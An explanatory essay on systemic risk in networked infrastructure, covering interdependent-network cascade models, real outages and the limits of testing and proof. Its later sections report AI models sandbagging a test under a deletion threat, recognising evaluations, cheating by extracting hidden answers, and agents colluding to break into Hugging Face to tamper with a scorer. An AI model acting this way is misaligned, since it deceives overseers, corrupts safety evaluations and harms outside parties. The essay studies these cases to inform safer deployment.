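When a cyberattack cut the grocery wholesaler UNFI off from its computers, shops could turn to other wholesalers. In a separate incident, the French blood service saved its plasma by moving it to other cold stores. Both recoveries depended on a nearby alternative that still worked. A planetary-scale network would tie food, power, transport and finance more closely together, so a single fault might reach both a supplier and its backup.

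Parts of a system can fail together in two ways. In a cascading failure, one part fails and causes others to fail, which is how the Iberian blackout spread. In a common-cause failure, supposedly independent parts fail at the same time because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input. Cutting the connections between parts can stop a cascade, but it doesn't prevent a common-cause failure, which can happen even when the parts aren't connected.

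### Helbing on networked risk

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, Helbing calls the danger of cascading failures within a network "systemic risk", and the greater danger when different kinds of network depend on each other "hyper-risk". He thinks systems become less stable as they grow, as their connections multiply, and as their owners remove spare capacity to save resources. A food network set to minimize costs would tend to cut spare capacity too.

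Helbing also claims that strongly connected systems can get out of control even when the people in charge are skilled and have all the data and technology they could want. One of his examples is a dense crowd, where small pushes pass from body to body and add up until they can kill people, although nobody meant any harm. If vital systems behave like this, a network's better data and faster calculations wouldn't be enough to control them.

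Part of his reasoning is statistical. If failures ten times as large are only five times as rare, the larger failures do twice as much damage in total. If this pattern holds at every size, the average damage per failure keeps rising as bigger failures occur, so past records would be a poor guide to the future. Real systems have a largest possible failure, so their average eventually settles, but perhaps only after a disaster.

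Helbing recommends redesigning such systems and stopping cascades as soon as they start, because a bigger cascade is more likely to keep growing. He argues in general terms from models and past disasters, and doesn't show how close any particular system is to getting out of control.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built the best-known model of this problem. Imagine a power grid whose stations need control signals from computers, and a computer network that needs electricity from the stations. Each station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. Within each network, the nodes (the stations or the computers) have random links to each other. The model works as follows:

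1. Some stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. In each network, only the nodes still connected to the largest surviving cluster keep working.
3. When a node stops working, its partner in the other network also stops. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more fails.

If both networks have the same average number of links per node, *k*, the equations reduce to:

single network: *S* = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kS*))

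coupled pair: *S* = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kS*))²

Here *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *S* is the share still working at the end. The term *e*^(−*kS*) is the chance that none of a node's links lead to the working cluster. In a single network, each working node needs at least one such link. In a coupled pair, the node and its partner both need one, so the bracket is squared. With an average of four links per node, the formulas give these results:

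| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working at the end in a single network | Still working at the end in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 87 percent | 84 percent |
| 80 percent | 76 percent | 71 percent |
| 70 percent | 65 percent | 56 percent |
| 62 percent | 55 percent | 37 percent |
| 60 percent | 53 percent | None |
| 30 percent | 9 percent | None |

The single network shrinks gradually and falls apart when only 25 percent of its nodes remain (1 ÷ 4). The pair falls apart all at once when about 61 percent remain (2.4554 ÷ 4), going from about 31 percent working to none. After minor damage the pair performs almost as well as the single network, so a good record of handling small faults would give little warning of collapse.

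The collapse can also slow so much partway through that an operator might reasonably think the worst was over. If 60 percent of the nodes survive the initial damage, the share still working after each round of failures is 53 percent, then 43, 39, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30, 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, 11 and 0. For six rounds in the middle, the pair loses less than 2 percentage points per round.

Some networks have a few hubs with a very large number of links. A single network of this kind withstands random failures well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that a coupled pair of them withstands such failures less well than a coupled pair whose links are spread more evenly. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub stops working when that node fails.

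*Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, 2022) reports the first laboratory test of the theory, using two layers of superconductor separated by an insulating film. When a grain in one layer stops superconducting, it gives off heat that can make grains in the other layer stop too. The change was abrupt, as the theory predicts, and the review *Multilayer network science* (2025) counts this as confirmation. But the experiment can't show whether power grids and computers depend on each other the way the model assumes.

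*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) runs the model on a map of real networks in Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. The run is a simulation, not a record of the actual blackout. It assigns each server to the nearest power station and assumes that a station shuts down whenever it loses its server. One failed station switches off four servers, three more servers lose their connections, and the failures spread back and forth until more than half of the system is down.

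### When connections help

Real systems rarely depend on each other completely. A server with an emergency generator can keep running when the local power station fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found in *Interdependent networks* (2010) that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. If every computer needs a power station but fewer than about 21 percent of the stations need a computer, failures still pass back and forth, but the computer network shrinks steadily.

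*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) gives a reason to doubt that reducing the dependence between systems will prevent sudden collapse. It models lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours, as in many power and road networks. Two coupled lattices collapse abruptly however few of their nodes depend on each other. If all of them do, the pair collapses once 17 percent of the nodes have failed, compared with 41 percent for a single lattice.

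A connection can also protect a network by letting a second network absorb some of its load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated networks in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours, which may then overload too. When they raised the share of nodes with a link to a second network from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent, the chance of a large cascade in the first network fell by 70 percent. Adding many more links raised the chance again, because the second network also passed load to the first. The links also increased the total load the two networks could carry, which made the largest cascades across both networks bigger. The owner of one grid might therefore add connections that protect that grid but make the largest cascades across all the connected grids worse.

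Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, asked what happens when one of two connected networks controls the other. In their 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid, power from a failed line moves to other lines, sometimes far away, and may overload them. A control centre uses a communication network to detect the overloads and quickly reduce supply or demand in the right places. They disabled 5 percent of the nodes and varied how much of the grid was connected to the control centre.

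| What happens to communications | Effect of connecting more of the grid |
|---|---|
| Batteries keep them running during a power failure | The grid copes better |
| They may fail where the power fails, and the control centre then loses touch with that place | The grid copes better |
| They may fail, and this immediately shuts down the local generators and customers | The grid copes worse |

Buldyrev and colleagues assume something close to the last row in their model and leave out the benefits of control. Korkali and colleagues consider that row unrealistic for a well-designed grid. The two models therefore differ mainly in what they assume a part does when it loses its connection. A power station whose governor keeps working without instructions can benefit from a network without depending on it.

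### When backups share a flaw

Engineers often protect a vital service by installing two units that can each do the job. Suppose each unit has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause they share, then:

chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

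With the shared cause, the chance of losing both units is one in 10,000, about 100 times what it would be if they failed independently. A third unit of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of losing everything to one in a billion, but with the shared cause the chance would still be about one in 10,000. Replacing one of the two units with a different design would be better.

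On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so people had to repair them by hand, which took days.

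The computers all received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike; they didn't pass the fault to each other. A hospital that kept a second computer as a backup could therefore lose both. CrowdStrike found in its own review that the program it had used to check the file also contained a bug. The company said it would send such updates to a small group of computers first in future.

### The flash crash of 2010

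On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of a debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. the investment firm Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the prices of 500 large US companies. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, put their value at over $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart*. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

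The rule makes the program sell slowly when few people are trading, but faster in a panic, when volume also rises. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds, first absorbed the selling and then added to it, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in the next minute. When *m* is 5, that is less than half a contract, and the effect dies away. When *m* is more than about 11, each round of sales is larger than the last, as in a grid where every disconnection causes more than one other.

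Traders also bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares in the companies they track, which carried the fall into the stock market. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that the Dow Jones index fell by 573 points, or about 5.5 percent, in five minutes. Many of the almost 8,000 stocks and funds traded that day fell by 5, 10 or even 15 percent before recovering, according to the official summary in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

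At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The stock market had no such rule, and CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, says share prices kept falling after the pause. CME was defending its own system, but the timing supports its account.

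Stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a very large fall, but the fall that day wasn't large enough to trigger them. According to the SEC, exchanges first added pauses for individual shares, but a single mistaken trade could trigger these. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that prevents trades outside a price band. It also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports.

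According to Encyclopedia.pub, these new rules proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many funds no longer matched the value of the shares they held. It also reports that US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market just before the 2010 crash, so the selling program may not have been the only cause.

### The AWS outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains an outage that began in its Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The fault was in software that updates the DNS records (the internet's address book) for a database service called DynamoDB. One program, the Planner, makes plans that list which machines should receive requests. Another program, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies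 of the Enactor in separate places so that the service could survive the loss of one. Two of them then interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was new but then ran so slowly that the plan became out of date.
2. The second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, although it was now the one in use.

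This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and none of the Enactors could repair the record. Running several Enactors protected AWS if one broke down, but it also made this failure possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other to conflict with.

Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, this system had so many servers to reconnect to that its attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some machines.

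New servers then went into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks kept failing, even on healthy equipment, and took some of it out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off part of the automation. The outage also affected customers outside Virginia. Some users of Redshift, a data service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because Redshift checked their credentials through Virginia.

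AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much equipment the health checks could remove.

### The US ground stop of 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped takeoffs across the United States from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Its contractor L3Harris had been replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. New routers at a radio site in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas began making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). These attempts disrupted communications at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. FAA staff turned off the responsible feature on all routers of that make.

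Airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights that Friday. They cancelled more than 6,150 on Saturday, partly because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, NDTV Profit (2026) reports. Officials said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or AI involvement.

L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. WPXI (2026) reports that L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, and that 68 routers of the same model were already running. The router manufacturer's parent company said the routers "did not fail". If both companies are right, the accident resembles those Perrow described, in which parts that each work as intended combine to cause a failure. But both have an interest in saying so, and L3Harris hasn't explained why the other 68 routers caused no trouble.

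Air traffic control also resembles the last row of the Polish grid experiment. Controllers can't safely direct aircraft they can't see or talk to, so losing communications stops flights, whereas a power station can keep generating for a while without instructions.

### What shared AI models would add

None of these failures required AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers what might happen if AI agents traded electricity on a smart grid. Agents might follow each other's trades and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. They might also develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. Testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal these risks, because they come from agents interacting. These are scenarios, so they don't show how likely the risks are.

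If many agents used the same model, they could make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 homes each have an agent that controls a 1-kilowatt battery charger, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of wrongly switching the charger on at the evening peak. If the mistakes are independent, the grid has to supply about 100 extra kilowatts each evening, and almost never more than 150. If the agents all make the mistake together, the grid supplies nothing extra on about nine evenings out of ten and 1,000 extra kilowatts on the other. The average is the same, but the second pattern is much more likely to overload a line.

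Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they would have different information about their homes and a model doesn't always respond in the same way. But in Anthropic's shop experiment, the shopkeeper and its manager ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which suggests that shared mistakes would be common. Shared mistakes would also weaken a backup. If half of the failures of a controller and its backup had a shared cause, instead of a tenth, they would fail together about once in 2,000 days instead of once in 10,000. Buying the backup from another company might not help much if both companies trained their models on similar data.

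### Whether AI could contain failures sooner

AI could also help to stop a cascade early. If the number of failed parts doubles every minute, stopping the cascade after five minutes instead of ten prevents about 97 percent of the failures. The control centre in the simulated Polish grid helped in this way without needing an AI agent. So did the controller simulated in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014), which works out which failures it can't prevent, then redirects power so that the remaining communication equipment keeps running and no line overloads. In many scenarios it came close to the best possible result.

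An agent might be more useful for diagnosis. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find the empty address record, and software that could search thousands of logs at once might have found it sooner. But some of the engineers' own tools had also stopped working, and they had to repair them before continuing the recovery. An agent that relied on the same services would have been unavailable too. To remain available during such a failure, an agent would have to run on separate computers with their own power and communications.

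Faster diagnosis would also shorten only part of the disruption, because the effects of all four failures lasted longer than the original fault:

| Event | Time until someone or something stopped the original fault | How long the effects lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 13 minutes | Less than an hour |
| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | Days |
| AWS outage | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14 and a half hours for most services |
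| US ground stop | About 4 hours | At least two days |

Share prices can recover in minutes, but airlines take longer because they have to fly their aircraft and crews back to where they belong. AI could help plan those flights but couldn't make them much faster.

Automatic containment can also spread a failure, as happened when AWS's health checks removed working equipment. An agent allowed to disconnect anything that looked faulty could do the same on a larger scale, so it would need a person's approval to disconnect more than a set amount. Most of the actions that worked in these cases were simple, such as pausing trades, limiting requests or turning off a feature. An agent could find the fault and recommend one of these actions, and a person or a program following fixed rules could carry it out.

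Even a very fast agent would have struggled to contain the CrowdStrike failure, because the computers crashed soon after they received the update. Protection against such failures has to be in place beforehand. Operators can send each change to a few sites first and keep some equipment that runs on different software. A network that updated all its controllers at once and used one model everywhere to save money would have neither safeguard.

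## What testing can show about rare failures

Testing an update on a few sites first would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes, but it wouldn't expose a fault that causes trouble once in a century. Ruling out such faults by watching a network run would take a very long time.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate *r*. The chance that it runs for a time *T* without a failure is

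chance of no failure = *e*^(−*rT*)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. By convention, a record is long enough if a system that failed at rate *r* would have had only a 5 percent chance of producing it. This happens when *rT* is about 3, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. So to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *r*, people need

clean operation = 3 ÷ *r*

| Claim about failures | Clean operation needed |
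|---|---|
| Less than one a year | 3 years |
| Less than one a century | 300 years |
| Less than one in a billion hours | About 342,000 years |

A single failure along the way raises the 3 to about 4.7.

The imaginary country that should accept a network only if it collapses less than once in 125 years would need 375 years without a collapse to show that a network meets this standard. A network that collapses once in 50 years on average has an 82 percent chance of running for ten years without a collapse, compared with 95 percent for one that collapses once in 200 years.

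In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft and other critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours of use. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

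Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no previous opinion should expect from a system that has run for a time *T* without failing:

chance of no failure for a further time *t* = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

After ten clean years, the odds of another ten are even, and the chance of another 90 is only 10 percent.

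Some software is very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learn that a system is this reliable only after it has run for a very long time or in a great many copies.

### Copies, near misses and track records

Running 10,000 copies at once cuts Butler and Finelli's wait from 1.14 million years to 114 years. A company with a million refrigeration controllers in service accumulates a million controller-years of operation every year, which is enough to detect some very rare faults.

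There would be only one planetary network. Testers could add up the operating time of its regional parts, but only to estimate the risk of failures that strike one region at a time. If 100 regions used the same model and received the same updates, one bad update could stop them all, so a year without failures in all 100 regions would count as only one year of evidence about that risk.

People could count near misses instead of catastrophes, since near misses are more common. If a network has 20 near misses a year and one in 2,000 turns into a catastrophe, it will have one catastrophe a century on average. Aviation has had enough accidents to estimate such ratios, but a new planetary network would have had none, so the one in 2,000 would be a guess. Small failures also may not help predict large ones. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a coupled pair of networks withstood minor damage almost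 as well as a single one and then collapsed all at once.

Investigating near misses can reveal their causes and prevent a repeat, though it doesn't give a failure rate. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the cases this year in which AI agents escaped their tests as near misses. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after any such incident, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

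Evidence from before the test can help too, if engineers have used the same methods successfully on similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much. If a method has worked on all *n* previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, then:

chance that it works next time = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If all *n* earlier projects succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in 12 chance of failure. The rule assumes that the earlier projects resemble the new one, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software. There have been no earlier planetary networks, so *n* is 0 and the rule gives even odds only because there is no evidence either way.

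Another shortcut is to test separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. As with backup units, this works only if their failures are independent. In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Nobody can establish independence by watching the versions run, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would most likely get through a century of testing without doing so.

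### Simulated centuries

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and engineers can now simulate longer periods of operation than they could ever observe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this, but said that trust in the results then depends on trust in the simulator and in the software that judges whether each answer is right.

Because of that doubt, more simulation can't lower the estimated risk below a certain level. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something that would cause a catastrophe every 20 years on average. Even if the network survives a million simulated years, the chance of catastrophe in the first real year is still 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The grid contests show how easily such omissions can happen, since they left out the voltage problems and relays that brought down the power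 grids of Spain and Portugal.

Rare failures are easier to test for in slow controllers, because engineers can test years of decisions in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing. A system with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years to meet the same standard. A climate controller acts once a year. If each trial took a second, engineers could run 3 million trials in 35 days, enough to show that the controller miscalculates less than once in a million years. But they would need 3 million realistic sets of temperatures and the right answer for each. The trials would also miss the greater danger, that the real climate responds differently from the model, because they would test only the controller's arithmetic.

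### Updates and a changing world

All these calculations become less favourable if operators keep changing the software. If they update a network every month and treat each version as new, no version has more than a month's record, and the formula rules out only failure rates above three a month.

They could instead count the whole history, arguing that each update changes very little. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Never updating the software isn't a solution either, because the network would soon be easy to hack.

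The rate of serious failures can also change when the software doesn't. If a food network worked well for ten years, shops might reasonably hold less stock and stop training people to take orders by hand. A fault that would once have emptied a few shelves could then leave a city hungry. The ten-year record would be a poor guide to the future because shops had reduced their safeguards in response to it.

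### Systems that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Programmers wrote that software to do this, but AI models can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

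In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note that threatened high-scoring models with deletion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out the right answers and then failed the test on purpose. It also reports that Apollo found leading models could reliably tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

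AI models seem to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested and was far more aware of its situation than earlier models. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

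Developers and testers have started to discount results when a model says it is being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't think the tests showed much because the model mentioned being tested so often. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed one of that model's internal signals for "this is a test", it misbehaved moderately more often. A forum thread started by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's account of both Apollo's tests and this experiment.

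A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this with six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked 37 freely available models to tell tests from real conversations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people, and 13 models did no better than chance. Some of the better models were recognising the format of a typical test. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.62.

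They also checked whether such cues changed behaviour. On average, models complied with 18 percent of harmful requests. This fell to about 13 percent when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the answer, and to about 12 percent when it said the situation was real. Because both cues reduced compliance, testers can't assume that models simply behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, or correct the results by adding a fixed safety margin. The models tested were much smaller than the leading ones, which may respond differently.

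A test can become much less informative if unsafe controllers can recognise it. Suppose half of all candidate controllers are unsafe, safe ones always pass, and unsafe ones pass one time in ten. A controller that passes then has a 9 percent chance of being unsafe. If the unsafe ones can recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, that chance is 47 percent, barely below the 50 percent before testing. A voltage regulator can't do this, and a narrow learned controller probably has little reason to, so the problem mainly concerns general AI agents.

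### When the score depends on cheating

An agent can also attack the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

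| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The rule of 3 ÷ *r* counts every hour without a detected failure as an hour without a failure, so it could underestimate how often such a model fails.

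### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond cheating inside a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 shared information without permission, and around 700 joined the attack.

The early explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. OpenAI (2026) then asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reasoning. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed the scorer would catch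 them. They seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation covered only one week and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Experts disagree about whether this was rogue behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that the agents did what their training had rewarded, and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls it negligence. OpenAI's own report gives this view some support. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. But OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour was as much to blame as its security, according to CyberScoop's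 *OpenAI*. One of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, also calls the incident a major warning shot.

Lax security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them tried to. They were still trying to score well, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they had a larger aim of their own. Even so, their behavior is a problem for anyone testing a power grid controller, because an agent that would attack an outside company to improve its score might also falsify the readings that engineers use to judge it.

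The incident also makes realistic tests harder to run. To stop an agent from recognising a test, engineers have to make the test resemble real work, perhaps with live data and connections to other systems, but the agent could escape through any of those connections.

### What tests can still do

Tests remain very good at finding faults, because one failure disproves a claim of safety. If a fault shows up in one situation out of 1,000, 3,000 random trials have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Engineers can find faults in far fewer trials by choosing situations they expect to be difficult. Malik's stress test took only 20 simulated runs to show that a shielded grid controller could still overload a line.

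Tests can also compare two versions of a system. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 1,000 simulated emergencies and the new one fails in 20. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the new version is probably better at handling emergencies of that kind. It could still be worse in rare emergencies. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can compare methods only where failures are fairly common.

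A third use is to decide how much authority a system should have. Suppose people will accept a certain amount of expected damage each year. After *T* clean years, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *T*, so the most that they should let a single failure cost is

largest acceptable failure = accepted damage per year × *T* ÷ 3

If they accept losses of $1 million a year, after three years without a failure they could let the system control equipment whose failure would cost up to $1 million. After 30 years without a failure, the limit would be $10 million. The record must come from similar work, and a major update should reset at least part of it. A trial period in which the system only gives advice would count for less.

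British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s set a similar limit. Designers were to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it, however good it seemed, and to provide other protection as well. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which engineers could run in three weeks at one simulated emergency a minute. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that a proposed British reactor required a failure rate of one in a billion. Testing for that rate at the same speed would take about 5,700 years.

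By the same rule, a controller whose failure could cost $1 billion would have to run for 3,000 years without a failure before people willing to accept an expected loss of $1 million a year could trust it on its record alone. This is why Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends that designers of life-critical computers use mathematical proof and keep their systems simple enough to make proof possible.

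## What can be proved before a system is put in charge

Unlike a test, which covers only the situations somebody tries, a proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions, including extremely rare ones. But a proof about a controller relies on a description of the world, and if that description is wrong, the controller may fail anyway.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a proof, before they put a powerful AI system in charge of anything critical. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent a decade.

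The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or at least proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. People don't need to understand the AI system's inner workings. They don't have to follow the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

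Each part comes in weaker and stronger versions:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that an AI learned from data and nobody can read | A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited | A model that someone has proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' impressions of what is safe | Written rules for a few properties that are easy to state exactly | Everything that people might want, in all circumstances |
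| Verifier | Whatever tests the developers think of | A proven limit on the chance of failure | A proof short enough for a person to read |

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak model.

### A proof that covers every minute

Let *x* be the gap between a grid's voltage and its target, scaled so that 1 is the largest safe gap in either direction. Every minute the controller removes a fifth of the gap, while customers, clouds and faults add a disturbance *w*:

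next *x* = 0.8*x* + *w*

Engineers have measured the disturbances and believe that *w* never exceeds 0.1 in size. The equation and this limit make up the world model. The specification is that the gap must never exceed 1. If the gap is no more than 1 now, a minute later it is no more than 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.9. That is still within 1, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

If *w* can reach 0.3, the sum becomes 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1, and the argument fails. The grid could fail too, since a run of bad minutes would take the gap from 1 to 1.1, 1.18, 1.24 and on towards 1.5. The proof's logic is still sound, but its assumption about *w* is now false. Nobody could discover this by rechecking the proof, so the engineers would have to measure the disturbances. They have some margin, because the proof works for any disturbance up to 0.2.

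Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, then over *n* steps:

chance that the system stays safe ≥ (1 − ε)*ⁿ*

With one step a minute and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.9 percent for a day, 59 percent for a year and half a percent for a decade. These are lower limits, and the system may do much better, but they are a good reason to give a proof an expiry date. The paper proposes letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

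### Certificates

The claim "the gap is no more than 1" is an invariant, a property that stays true at every step. An invariant proves a system safe if it holds at the start, no step breaks it, and it rules out the bad outcome. An engineer can check all three conditions without running the system. Kang and Kim (2026) give these conditions in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, where Π₁ means a claim about every case and Σ₁ means a claim that at least one case exists.

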